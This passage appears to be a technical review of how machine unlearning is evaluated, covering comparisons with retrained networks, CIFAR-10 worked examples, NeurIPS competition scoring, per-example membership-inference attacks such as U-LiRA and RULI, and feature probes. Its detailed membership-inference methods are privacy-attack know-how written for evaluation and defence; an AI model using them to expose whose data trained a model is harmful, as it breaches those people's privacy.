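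RMU added little protection beyond what filtering had provided. Suppression added a great deal, and its advantage grew with model size, starting from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. The suppressed model is harder to teach medicine than a model trained on less medical text, so it resists relearning more than a retrained model would. That suits a developer who plans to publish the weights and fears misuse, but it doesn't make the suppressed model a closer match to a retrained one.

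Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Glarou and Jaggi included RepSelect or the combination of MLP breaking, CIR and MCU in these comparisons. After relearning, models unlearned with either method had much less of the removed knowledge than models unlearned with RMU alone, so the gap between unlearned and filtered models may be smaller than these experiments suggest.

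## Comparing the result with a retrained model

For image classifiers, researchers can usually retrain a network without the forget set and compare the unlearned network with it. They usually report the gap between the two networks' accuracies on the retain set, on the forget set and on test images that neither network trained on.

The retrained network should differ from the original only in its training data. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which deals with unreliable data for judging people's engagement from video clips, kept the architecture, preprocessing and training procedure the same and left out only the clips of the people to be forgotten.

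### How many networks to train

One retrained network isn't a reliable target, because another random seed would have produced a different network. In Di and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the forget accuracy of retrained networks had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. If the variation is roughly normal, two retrained networks differ by about half a point on average, so a gap of that size doesn't count against an unlearning method. Averaging the forget accuracy of three retrained networks gives a standard error of 0.25 points, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 19 networks.

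Small forget sets give noisier results. In Mirlach and colleagues' experiments, the forget accuracy of retrained networks had a standard deviation of 0.38 points with 4,500 forget images and 1.24 points with 450, close to what is expected from the random choice of images alone. Ideally, the runs would vary the choice of forget images, the seed of the original network and the seed of the unlearning procedure.

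Averaging scores before comparing them can also hide errors. Suppose retrained networks score 93% on the forget set, and two unlearned networks score 90% and 96%. The gap between the averages is zero, although each unlearned network is off by three points. Computing the size of the gap for each run and then averaging is safer. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a population of retrained models as its reference, so an unlearned model only has to fall within their range, not match any one of them.

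The running time of unlearning is easiest to interpret as a fraction of the time retraining takes on the same hardware, and it should include the time spent on tuning. If unlearning takes a tenth as long as retraining, trying ten settings takes as long as retraining once.

### A worked example

The next table uses Di and colleagues' results for removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The game is their own method, which trains the network against a membership tester. Accuracies are in percent, with standard deviations.

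| Network | Retain | Forget | Test | Gaps (retain, forget, test) | Mean gap | Share of retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.96 ± 0.01 | 92.30 ± 0.43 | 92.91 ± 0.22 | – | – | 100% |
| Game | 99.48 ± 0.29 | 93.51 ± 0.70 | 89.40 ± 0.48 | 0.48, 1.21, 3.51 | 1.73 | 10% |
| Random labels | 99.88 ± 0.01 | 98.10 ± 0.25 | 92.17 ± 0.08 | 0.08, 5.80, 0.74 | 2.21 | 6% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.96 ± 0.01 | 99.95 ± 0.03 | 93.04 ± 0.07 | 0.00, 7.65, 0.13 | 2.59 | 1% |
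| Fine-tuning | 98.86 ± 0.55 | 98.51 ± 0.56 | 91.14 ± 0.50 | 1.10, 6.21, 1.77 | 3.03 | 3% |

The game has the smallest mean gap, but its gap on test accuracy is clearly larger than that of random labels. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of a gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The test gaps are then 3.51 ± 0.53 for the game and 0.74 ± 0.23 for random labels, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

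Which method is closer to the retrained model overall depends on how the three gaps are weighted. If the forget gap has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the average gap is 1.21w + 2.00(1 − w) for the game and 5.80w + 0.41(1 − w) for random labels. These are equal at w = 0.26. The game does better under the plain mean, where w is a third, but would do worse if w were a fifth. No weighting is correct for everyone, because a lower test accuracy affects everyone who uses the model, while a large forget gap mostly concerns the people whose data was meant to be forgotten. It is therefore best to report the gaps separately.

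Absolute gaps also omit the direction of the difference. The retrained network is 0.6 points less accurate on forget images than on test images. After the game, the network is still 4.1 points more accurate on forget images than on unseen test images, compared with 5.9 points after training with random labels. The game's forget accuracy is therefore close to the target partly because the network became less accurate overall.

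Gradient ascent evidently removed almost nothing, since the network still classified 99.95% of the forget images correctly. Yet its mean gap is smaller than fine-tuning's, because an unchanged network scores well on two of the three measures. A comparison should therefore include the original network. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that the original and retrained models can look nearly alike, in which case an evaluator may miss a deletion even when unlearning is exact.

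Mirlach and colleagues report three average gaps for removing 1% of CIFAR-10, and their results show how much the choice of measures matters. The first average covers the three accuracies and a strong membership test, the second covers only test accuracy and that same membership test, and the third covers the three accuracies and a simpler membership test.

| Network | Three accuracies and strong test | Test accuracy and strong test | Three accuracies and simple test |
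|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 3.88 ± 0.90 | 5.14 ± 0.93 | 3.78 ± 0.40 |
| ReGUn | 1.21 ± 0.26 | 1.99 ± 0.44 | 2.22 ± 0.70 |
| SalUn | 1.64 ± 0.21 | 2.34 ± 0.16 | 1.97 ± 0.91 |
| Bad teacher | 1.94 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.16 | 2.53 ± 0.08 |
| AMUN | 3.94 ± 1.56 | 3.90 ± 1.33 | 4.68 ± 0.79 |

A different method does best on each average, and AMUN does worse than no unlearning on two of them. ReGUn's average of 1.21 also appears to be a mistake. Its published accuracies differ from the retrained network's by 0.63, 1.11 and 3.41 points, so the average would be about 1.29 even if the membership scores matched perfectly. With the published membership score, it is at least 1.56, about the same as SalUn's.

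### Why the target is not zero accuracy or chance

The retrained network in the worked example classified 92% of the forget images correctly, so forgetting images does not require misclassifying them. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that such images come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. Training a network to misclassify them therefore conflicts with keeping its test accuracy, and it destabilizes methods that use wrong labels or raise the loss.

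Test accuracy isn't always the right target either. In the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, the original network predicted people's age group correctly for 96.4% of test photographs. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the retrained networks were correct for only 85.6% of the forget set. That set contained every photograph of certain people, all from two of the ten age groups, so it was not a random sample of the data. A method that adjusted forget accuracy to match test accuracy would have missed the retrained networks' accuracy by about 11 points.

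When the request covers a whole class, the retrained network's accuracy on that class is zero, and chance is the wrong target for a membership test. The table shows Di and colleagues' results for removing one class of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance between the losses on forget images and on test images. When one group has higher losses throughout, this distance is the difference between the two average losses.

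| Network | Accuracy on removed class | Test accuracy | Membership test accuracy | Distance between losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 93.3% | 99.35% | 9.6 |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 93.3% | 99.2% | 6.4 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 92.7% | 100.0% | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.4% | 92.3% | 99.2% | 0.9 |

The retrained network's score of 99.35% on the membership test reflects its ignorance of the class, not leftover training.

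A network can reach zero accuracy without matching a retrained one. SCRUB and retraining both reach it, but SCRUB makes the network far more confident in its wrong answers, so someone looking at the losses could easily tell the two networks apart. Training on random labels comes very close to retraining on all the accuracies here, although it left a forget gap of 5.8 points when the images were scattered across classes.

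### Tuning without a retrained model

Researchers often use the retrained model to choose the learning rate or the stopping point, although a user wouldn't have a retrained model. *UnAct* (2026), which removes classes by altering a network's activations, reports only the settings that give the smallest gap from a retrained network. Such results show how well a method can do with ideal settings, and a user who has to choose settings without a retrained model may do worse.

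*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for language models, recommends tuning only on measures that a developer would have, such as performance on the forget set and general ability. Tuning on test data is normally cheating, but a developer can test on the forget set repeatedly because it is the data to be removed. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) also chooses settings without retraining, using the same rule for every method.

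Di and colleagues chose the settings with the largest difference between validation accuracy and the accuracy of a membership test. This rule needs no retrained model, but it can rank results quite differently from a comparison with one. With the test figures from the worked example, the difference is 42.2 for the retrained network, 40.0 for random labels, 38.0 for gradient ascent and 37.4 for the game. The rule would rank a network that had forgotten almost nothing above the one with the smallest mean gap. It also fails when forgetting whole classes, where a good membership score is the wrong target.

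Removing a whole class is the easiest case to tune, because the retrained network's forget accuracy is known to be zero. *UnAct* describes choosing, from the settings that reach zero, the one with the highest retain accuracy, preferably measured on separate validation images. As SCRUB's losses show, one should also check that the network hasn't become far too confident in its wrong answers.

For a random forget set, held-out images can replace the retrained network as the reference, as they do in ReGUn. After unlearning, accuracy and losses should be similar on the forget set and the held-out images. The original network is a poor substitute for the retrained one. Mirlach and colleagues found that the two networks disagreed about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much on forget images as on held-out ones for CIFAR-10, and up to 4 times as much for Tiny ImageNet. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical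 Independence* (2026) proposes another test that needs no retraining. It is a test for the statistical dependence that training on the forget set would leave behind.

Another option is to retrain once, tune the unlearning method on that request, and reuse the settings for later requests. This is risky when the data changes. *UnAct* reports that SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, needed a strength setting of 8 on one dataset and 50 on another. With settings carried over from another dataset, SSD's combined gap in retain and forget accuracy reached 32 points, and a related method's gap reached 94.

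For language models, the reference may have to be a substitute, such as an earlier copy. Yoon and colleagues ask researchers working with these models to state clearly what the reference is and to test for abilities the model may have gained from the forget set.

Even a comparison with a true retrained model can mislead if the test questions are too narrow. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught language models invented facts and then tried to remove them. Some of the resulting models matched the retrained model on the questions used in unlearning. But on other facts that should also have been removed, their loss was still 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

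Yang and Yeung also tried tests that need no retrained model, in 45 combinations of model and random seed. A fixed threshold for retained facts worked badly, because the model before unlearning failed it in 41 cases even though it knew those facts by construction. A test on new questions, with the model from before training on the invented facts as its baseline, worked much better. It rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. But when they suppressed the facts without removing them, the test detected this in only 35 cases, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient to show that the facts are gone.

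### Choosing the forget set

Results also depend on which examples the researchers decide to remove. In 2024, Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Challenging Forgets*, showed that scores for the same method can vary widely between random forget sets. They proposed searching for the worst case instead. Let wᵢ be 1 if image i is in the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let θ(w) be the network after unlearning that set. For a forget set of fixed size, the search minimises

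Σᵢ wᵢ × loss(θ(w), image i) + γ‖w‖²,

where γ is a small constant. In other words, it looks for images that the network still classifies well after unlearning. Each change to the set changes the unlearned network, so this is a problem with two levels, like the Stackelberg game. Fan and colleagues made it affordable with an approximation that uses only the signs of the gradients.

On CIFAR-10, the L1-sparse method misclassified fewer images in the worst-case sets than in random ones, and the results varied less from run to run. Retraining without the worst-case sets didn't harm accuracy on the remaining data.

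However, the search minimises the loss after unlearning without subtracting a retrained network's loss. It therefore favours ordinary images, which retrained networks also seem to classify well, over the mislabelled or unusual ones that a network has to memorise.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) suggests making whole-class unlearning requests difficult in a different way, by removing the classes that resemble those in a later task. This makes it easier to detect useful features that survive unlearning.

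### Side effects on related classes and styles

Average accuracy can hide serious damage to one class. If a network has 25 remaining classes of equal size and loses 75 points of accuracy on one of them, the average falls by only three points. The comparison with a retrained network should therefore also cover each class separately, especially those closest to the forgotten one.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) studied such damage on DomainNet, using 26 classes in four styles: photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. They made the network forget only the sketches of one class. The network gives each pair of image and label a number called its energy, and predicts the label with the lowest energy. Unlearning raises the energy of the forgotten pairs and keeps the energy of the others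 close to its original value.

Removing the sketches of tigers, lions or scissors also made the network forget that class in the other styles. Its error rate reached 98% for lions and 99% for scissors. Accuracy on similar classes also fell. Removing tigers lowered accuracy on lions by 75%, and removing scissors lowered accuracy on pliers by 46%. The median drop was 28% for similar classes and 11% for the others.

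Ahmed and colleagues regard some of this spread as useful. If a model has to forget someone's face, for example, it may be safer for it to forget very similar faces too. But retraining wouldn't spread the forgetting in this way. A network retrained without sketches of tigers would still learn from photographs, clip art and paintings of them, so it would still recognise tigers in those styles and probably in many sketches.

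Part of the spread is also deliberate. Ahmed and colleagues' method includes a term that weakens the network's predictions on retained images in proportion to how much their features, computed by a separate image model, resemble those of the forgotten images. They say some spread occurs without this term because all classes share the same feature extractor. When they switched the term off and removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time, the other nine kept 98.5% of their accuracy on average, so severe side effects are not inevitable.

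### Comparing many models at once

Unlearning is defined in terms of distributions of models, but average accuracies reveal little about how individual examples behave across those distributions. The NeurIPS competition measured this behaviour directly. About 1,200 teams submitted programs to make a ResNet-18 forget photographs of certain people, roughly 2% of its training data. The organisers ran each program 512 times and compared the resulting networks with 512 retrained ones. A program had to finish all its runs within eight hours, which limited each run to about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

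For each forget image, they recorded the probability p that each network gave the correct answer and converted it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values closer to a normal distribution. They then looked for the rule that best separated the unlearned networks from the retrained ones. The rules used either one threshold or two. Two thresholds help when both groups have the same average value but the unlearned networks' values cluster more tightly around it.

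Suppose the best rule mistakes a share a of the retrained networks for unlearned ones, and a share b of the unlearned networks for retrained ones. The estimate of ε for that image is then the larger of

log((1 − δ − a)/b) and log((1 − δ − b)/a).

If a is 10%, b is 20% and δ is zero, these are 1.5 and 2.1, so ε is 2.1. The image's points halve with every additional 0.5 in ε, so this image would get a sixteenth as many points as one with ε below 0.5. The average over all forget images is the forgetting score F, and

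final score = F × (retain accuracy / retrained model's) × (test accuracy / retrained model's).

The forgetting score F was often inconsistent with the accuracy gap. Several methods had similar gaps on the forget set but very different values of F. This can happen because errors on different images cancel out in an average accuracy but not in F. The organisers concluded that the accuracy gap is a poor substitute for comparing distributions.

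Several entries beat established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. One entry, among the best at forgetting, reset 99% of the weights in most layers and then trained on the retain set, but it also lost the most accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the entries because their developers could see their scores on this measure and improve them. However, the organisers kept the attack details secret and used a new forget set for the final ranking.

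The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. The most rigorous version requires 1,024 new retrained networks for each of 20 repetitions, or 20,480 in all. Reusing one set of 1,024 gave nearly the same ranking. The version used in the competition also reused a single original network, and it underestimated one of the leading methods. Even these reduced versions take far more computation than retraining once, so they make sense only if the results carry over to later requests. When the organisers tested the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no new tuning, some but not all of the leading entries still beat the established methods.

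## Testing whether membership can still be detected

After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell a deleted example from one that was never in the training data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) tests this by adapting Carlini and colleagues' membership game. A challenger trains a network, unlearns a forget set, and tosses a coin to choose either an example from the forget set or a new one from the same source. The adversary receives the example and the unlearned network, and guesses whether the example came from the forget set. The adversary knows the training and unlearning procedures and can practise on any number of other networks.

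### One rule for every example

The tests that need the least computation apply a single rule to all examples. In a common version, like the first test in the SURE experiments, the tester trains a classifier on the network's losses for half of the forget images and an equal number of unseen ones, then scores it on the remaining images. Other versions use the entropy of the predictions instead of the loss, or derive the rule from practice networks.

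Such group tests don't account for some images being harder than others. A network might give the correct class a probability of 88% for an odd picture it never trained on, and 98% for a typical one. A probability of 98% would therefore suggest that the network had trained on the odd picture, but would be normal for the typical one. A group test has to treat both the same way.

### A separate test for each example

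Carlini and colleagues solved this problem for ordinary membership tests with a likelihood-ratio test called LiRA, and Hayes and colleagues adapted it to unlearning as U-LiRA. To test one image, the adversary trains many practice networks, known as shadow models. Some of them train on the image and then unlearn it, while others never train on it. For each network, the adversary records the probability p of the correct class and converts it to the confidence c = log(p/(1 − p)). The adversary then fits a normal distribution to each group of confidences and computes

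Λ = (density of c among networks that unlearned the image) / (density of c among networks that never trained on it),

where c is now the confidence of the network under test. If Λ is above 1, the adversary guesses that the image was in the forget set.

Suppose the confidence averages 4 in unlearned networks and 2 in retrained ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The logarithm of the ratio is then

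log Λ = (c − 2)²/2 − (c − 4)²/2 = 2c − 6.

If the network under test has a confidence c of 3.5, Λ is e, or about 2.7. With a fair coin, the probability that the image was in the forget set is 2.7/3.7, or 73%. Guessing "unlearned" whenever c exceeds 3 is right 84% of the time.

Now suppose the forget set contains equal numbers of odd and typical images. The odd images behave as above, with an average confidence of 4 after unlearning and 2 in retrained networks, because the unlearned network retains information about them. The typical images average 2 after unlearning and 4 in retrained networks, because the method damaged the network's knowledge of them. In both kinds of network, half the images have an average confidence of 4 and the other half 2, and the overall distribution of confidences is identical. No group test based on confidence can therefore do better than chance, although a per-example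 test is still right 84% of the time on every image.

### Few false alarms, and the bound on ε

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm a membership test can do. A tester might have 1,000 photographs, 100 from the forget set and 900 that were never in the training data. A test that flags 60% of the forget-set photographs and 40% of the others produces 60 correct flags and 360 false ones. A second test that flags 10% of the forget-set photographs and 1% of the others produces ten correct flags and nine false ones. On an equal mix of the two groups, the second test is less accurate (54.5% against 60%), but a photograph it flags is much more likely to have been in the forget set.

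Researchers therefore report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of deleted examples that the test flags, at a low false positive rate (FPR), the share of unseen examples that it flags by mistake. This pair of numbers also bounds the ε in the definition of unlearning. "The test flags this network" is one of the outcomes that the definition covers, so if the false positive rate comes from retrained networks,

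TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ log((TPR − δ)/FPR).

A true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1% means that ε is at least log 10, or 2.3, when δ is zero. The test with rates of 60% and 40% shows only that ε is at least 0.4. The bound also holds for rates averaged over many examples, because the inequality holds for each example.

Low false positive rates are hard to measure. If a test flags two of 200 unseen images, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. An observed true positive rate of 10% would then put the bound on ε anywhere between 1.0 and 4.4, even ignoring the uncertainty in the 10%. If the test flags no unseen images, the formula gives infinity. *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the organisers' report on the NeurIPS competition, discards any threshold at which exactly one of the two error rates is zero, on the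 assumption that the zero comes from having too few samples.

### How much the group tests missed

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each network, they then ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets of 200 dog photographs, which produced 10,240 unlearned networks per method. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. For every dog photograph, U-LiRA had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

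Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best group test were about equally accurate, both above 78%. After unlearning with SCRUB or L1-sparse, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as that of the group test, whose accuracy fell below 55%. The group test alone would therefore have understated how much trace remained, even though it had the benefit of learning its rule from the target network itself. A likely reason U-LiRA did better is that training raises the network's confidence on almost every image, so one rule works for all of them, whereas unlearning leaves the confidence too high on some images and too low on others. Some images in every forget set were easier to identify after unlearning than before.

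They found a larger difference on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 unusual ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of personal information and 100 false answers. They tried to make the model unlearn each group of 100, either by raising the loss on that group or by training further on the remaining data. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the personal information or the false answers. The random strings were hardest to detect after two epochs of unlearning. After that, their loss became much higher than in models that had never trained on them, which made them easy to identify again. These are extreme cases, because the model had memorised every answer word for word. The adversary also had only ten shadow models of each kind.

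### Choosing which examples to test

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that the choice of examples can matter more than the choice of test. Networks hardly memorise most images, so a random forget set contains few that are at risk. The team first used an ordinary LiRA attack to sort CIFAR-10 images into vulnerable ones, which it identified easily, and protected ones. They then tested several unlearning methods with their own per-example test, RULI. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. In the last column, the forget set contains both kinds of image, but the rate covers only the vulnerable ones.

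| Method | Random images | Vulnerable images only | Vulnerable images mixed with protected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

Mixing the two kinds made the vulnerable images easier to detect for every method except NegGrad+. Naderloui and colleagues suspect the cause is averaging the gradient over a batch, which gives the vulnerable images a weaker update than they need. The figures come from single runs with a few hundred images at most, so small differences are weak evidence.

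A separate comparison, averaged over ten runs, changed the examples and the test one at a time. With SCRUB, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random images from one class at a false positive rate of 1%. Switching to vulnerable images raised this to 8.6%, and switching to RULI as well raised it to 11.8%. On random images from one class, RULI detected only 1.7%. A group test remained weak even on the vulnerable images. Across the methods on CIFAR-10, RULI's true positive rate was on average about 12 times as high.

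RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA combines. To test whether membership is detectable, it compares networks that unlearned an image with networks that never trained on that image but unlearned others. Neither kind is a retrained network, so the bound on ε is weaker. If each kind is within a factor of e^ε of retraining, the two can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε). SCRUB's rate of 11.8% therefore shows only that ε is at least half of log 11.8, or about 1.2.

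RULI tests whether unlearning resembles retraining by comparing unlearned networks with networks trained normally without the image. (The normally trained networks were still trained on the other forget images, so they are not quite retrained networks.) L1-sparse was the best method at hiding membership, with the membership test right only 54.4% of the time. But it did worse than SCRUB in the comparison with normal training, which was right 81.1% of the time for L1-sparse and 67.4% for SCRUB.

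This may be because L1-sparse made the network forget images it should have kept. The network correctly classified only 45% of the vulnerable images in the retain set, compared with 96% for a retrained network. Its accuracy on the whole retain set was 95%, so the average hid most of this loss. Naderloui and colleagues set about 60% of the weights to zero, but reducing this to 7% changed the accuracy on those vulnerable images by only one or two points.

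They found similar problems in small language models. After they used gradient ascent to remove short memorised word sequences, RULI detected up to 54% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. The review of auditing methods in *SMI* (2026) describes other work that measures how far each example has been forgotten instead of whether it has.

### Exposing the people who stayed

Unlearning can also make examples in the retain set easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's estimates for retained dog photographs before and after unlearning. More than half of these photographs became easier to identify with SCRUB and L1-sparse, and nearly 70% did with NegGrad+. All three methods train further on the retain set, which can make the network overfit to it more. Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting the effect by adding noise during this training, as differential privacy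 does.

Retraining from scratch may have a similar effect. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran an existing group test on ResNet-18 networks before and after retraining without the forget set. The table gives the percentage of retained images that the test correctly identified as training data.

| Dataset | Original network | Retrained network |
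|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 | 90.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.3 | 83.4 |

These figures are true positive rates without the matching false positive rates. A test that labelled more images as training data after retraining, whether or not they were, would produce the same increase, so the table alone doesn't prove that the retained images became more exposed. If they did become more exposed, an unlearning method that matched retraining perfectly would expose them too.

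### Holding the model from before and after

Comparing a model before and after a deletion can reveal which records were removed, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with exact deletions. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same comparison to identify the records that remained.

Their test measures how much the probability of the correct class changes between the two networks:

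Δ = p_after − p_before.

A network that has memorised an image gives it nearly the same probability each time, whereas predictions on unseen images vary more. The tester uses shadow models to learn the distributions of Δ for retained and unseen images, then applies a likelihood ratio, using the same two distributions for every image. In the main experiment, unlearning meant retraining without 5% of the training data. The table gives the test's accuracy in percent with one network or both. SVHN is a set of house-number images, and All-CNN is a small image network.

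| Data and network | Original only | Retrained only | Both | Fall in accuracy on new images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 14.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 82.2 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 4.6 points |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 0.6 points |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 68.7 | 69.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 points |

The last column casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 results. Removing 5% of the data should hardly affect accuracy on new images, so a fall of 14 points suggests that something else differed between the two training runs. Such a difference would make predictions on unseen images change more and the attack look stronger. The SVHN results don't have this problem, and the second network still added about 12 points there.

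Some of this gain probably comes from having a second network rather than from the deletion, since two networks trained on the same data with different seeds would also agree more on training images than on unseen ones. Testing such a pair would show how large that part of the gain is. One person also rarely supplies 5% of a training set. The attack still worked when the deletion request covered 2.5%, but a typical user's photographs would make up far less than that.

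Fu and colleagues extend the game to three possible answers: forgotten, retained or unseen. They train one classifier on the differences or sums of the class probabilities from two versions of the network, one from before deletion and one from after. Running an ordinary membership test on each version and combining the results, so that "member, then non-member" means forgotten, is simpler, but the two tests can contradict each other by calling an image a non-member before deletion and a member afterwards. On Tiny ImageNet, with SISA as the unlearning method, the classifier identified the right group 95.6% of the time. SISA splits the data among several networks and retrains only those that trained on the deleted examples. For retained examples, using both versions was up to 22.7% more accurate than the best attack on one version.

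Defences reduce the model's accuracy. When Xue and colleagues trained with differential privacy, their attack's success rate fell to 51–53% against retrained networks, but accuracy on new images dropped by 33 to 43 points. Fu and colleagues compared differential privacy, returning only labels, and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

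### Training against the test

If a method trains a network to defeat a membership test, a good score on that test is weak evidence that the method removed the trace, because training can lower the test's accuracy in other ways. As in the earlier example, a network trained against a group test on confidences could pass by being too confident on odd images and not confident enough on typical ones. Using the same test to choose the learning rate or stopping point also weakens the evidence, but to a lesser degree.

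In *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train the network against an attacker who can query both the original and the unlearned version. They also propose measuring privacy by the attacker's advantage, which is the difference between the probability the attacker assigns to a deletion and an ideal value of 0.5. An exactly retrained network could score badly on this measure, because comparing the old and new versions can reveal a deletion even when the new one retains nothing of the deleted data. A low advantage may be desirable in itself, but it doesn't show that the network resembles a retrained one.

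Researchers usually judge the method with an attack held back from training, as the organisers of the NeurIPS competition did. This makes the evidence much stronger, especially if the new attack is very different from the one used in training. Two attacks that apply one loss threshold to every example miss the same things. A per-example test on vulnerable images is a more demanding check on a method trained against a group test. Repeated scoring also makes the held-back attack less secret. The competition received 1,923 submissions, and entrants could use their public scores to work out what scored well against the hidden attacks.

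A method's failure on a test is more informative when the method was trained to pass that test. Hayes and colleagues ran such a test on the random strings in PaLM 2. They stopped unlearning a string once its probability fell below its average in models that had never trained on it, and stopped altogether when more than half the strings had reached that point. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%. Unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of those already finished, probably because the model was learning to treat every random string as unlikely.

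### What a failed attack shows

Barring sampling error, a successful attack proves that a trace remains and puts a lower bound on ε. A failed attack sets no upper bound, because a better attack might succeed, but it suggests that attackers with similar knowledge and resources would have little success against the examples tested.

U-LiRA is a strong test, but it can fail because it assumes that confidences follow a normal distribution, and unlearning can split them into two clusters. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the two clusters together had nearly the same mean and variance as the confidences of networks that had never trained on the example. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the shape of the distributions from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. On one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.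 RULI estimates the shape for this reason.

Testing only one network can also give a misleading result by chance. Hayes and colleagues took one image that U-LiRA could usually identify and ran the test on 100 networks that had been put through unlearning for that image and differed only in the order of their training batches. For ten of them, the test wrongly indicated that the network had forgotten the image.

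### The number of models required

A group test on losses needs no extra networks, but per-example tests often take far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment required 256 training runs and 10,240 unlearning runs for each method. Xue and colleagues' attack needs only four original shadow models and 64 retrained versions of them, because it doesn't fit separate distributions for each image.

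Naderloui and colleagues reduce the computation by using each of their 90 shadow models for many images. In a given model, one image may be in the forget set, another in the retain set and a third left out. For 1,200 images, with 30 unlearned models per image, they estimate that RULI takes 36 times as long as training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA. The figure for RULI seems low, because each image is in the forget set of only a third of the models, so 30 unlearned models per image would require about 90 models.

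Group tests may be good enough for choosing between methods, since Hayes and colleagues found that they ranked the methods in much the same order as U-LiRA, but they can't support claims about how much protection a method provides. For large language models, per-example tests have so far been practical mainly when the data to be forgotten came from a short round of fine-tuning. Hayes and colleagues could test PaLM 2 because each shadow model only had to be fine-tuned on at most 1,300 examples. Naderloui and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and a model with 70 million parameters, and warn that per-example tests may be impractical for commercial-sized models.

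## Testing what the hidden features still encode

A network can score zero on a removed class while its hidden features still separate that class from all the others. Sepahvand and colleagues ran two membership tests on SURE's features to check whether an image was in the training data. Most of the later work instead tests whether the features still identify a forgotten class.

### Probes and class centres

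The most common test uses a linear probe. The tester freezes the feature extractor, discards the head, and trains a new linear classifier, the probe, on the features of labelled images from every class, including the forgotten one. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new images. The probe computes only one weighted sum per class, so it can do well only if the features already separate the classes.

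The nearest-class-centre test needs no training. The tester averages the features of each class's training images to get a centre μ_k, then assigns a new image x to

the class k that minimises ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖.

A test based on distance is usually harder to pass than a probe. A probe can give a large weight to a direction in which two classes differ only slightly, but distance weights every direction equally, so the class has to form its own cluster to pass.

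Gao and colleagues applied both tests to seven unlearning methods. They removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18 and averaged the results. Two of these methods are new to this report. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to damage its knowledge of the class, then repairs the network by training on retained images. The SVD method removes directions associated with the class from the weights without any training. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

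| Network | Retained classes, output | Forgotten class, output | Forgotten class, linear probe | Forgotten class, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 94.7 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.3 | 47.7 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| Random labels | 92.9 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 93.2 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| UNSIR | 91.8 | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| SCRUB | 91.4 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
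| NegGrad+ | 92.9 | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| SVD | 92.0 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

After training on random labels, the network never gave the right answer for the forgotten class, but a probe on its features was right 92.5% of the time, almost as often as with the original network. When Gao and colleagues tracked this method as it removed the aeroplane class, output accuracy fell to zero within the first few iterations, while the results of both feature tests hardly changed.

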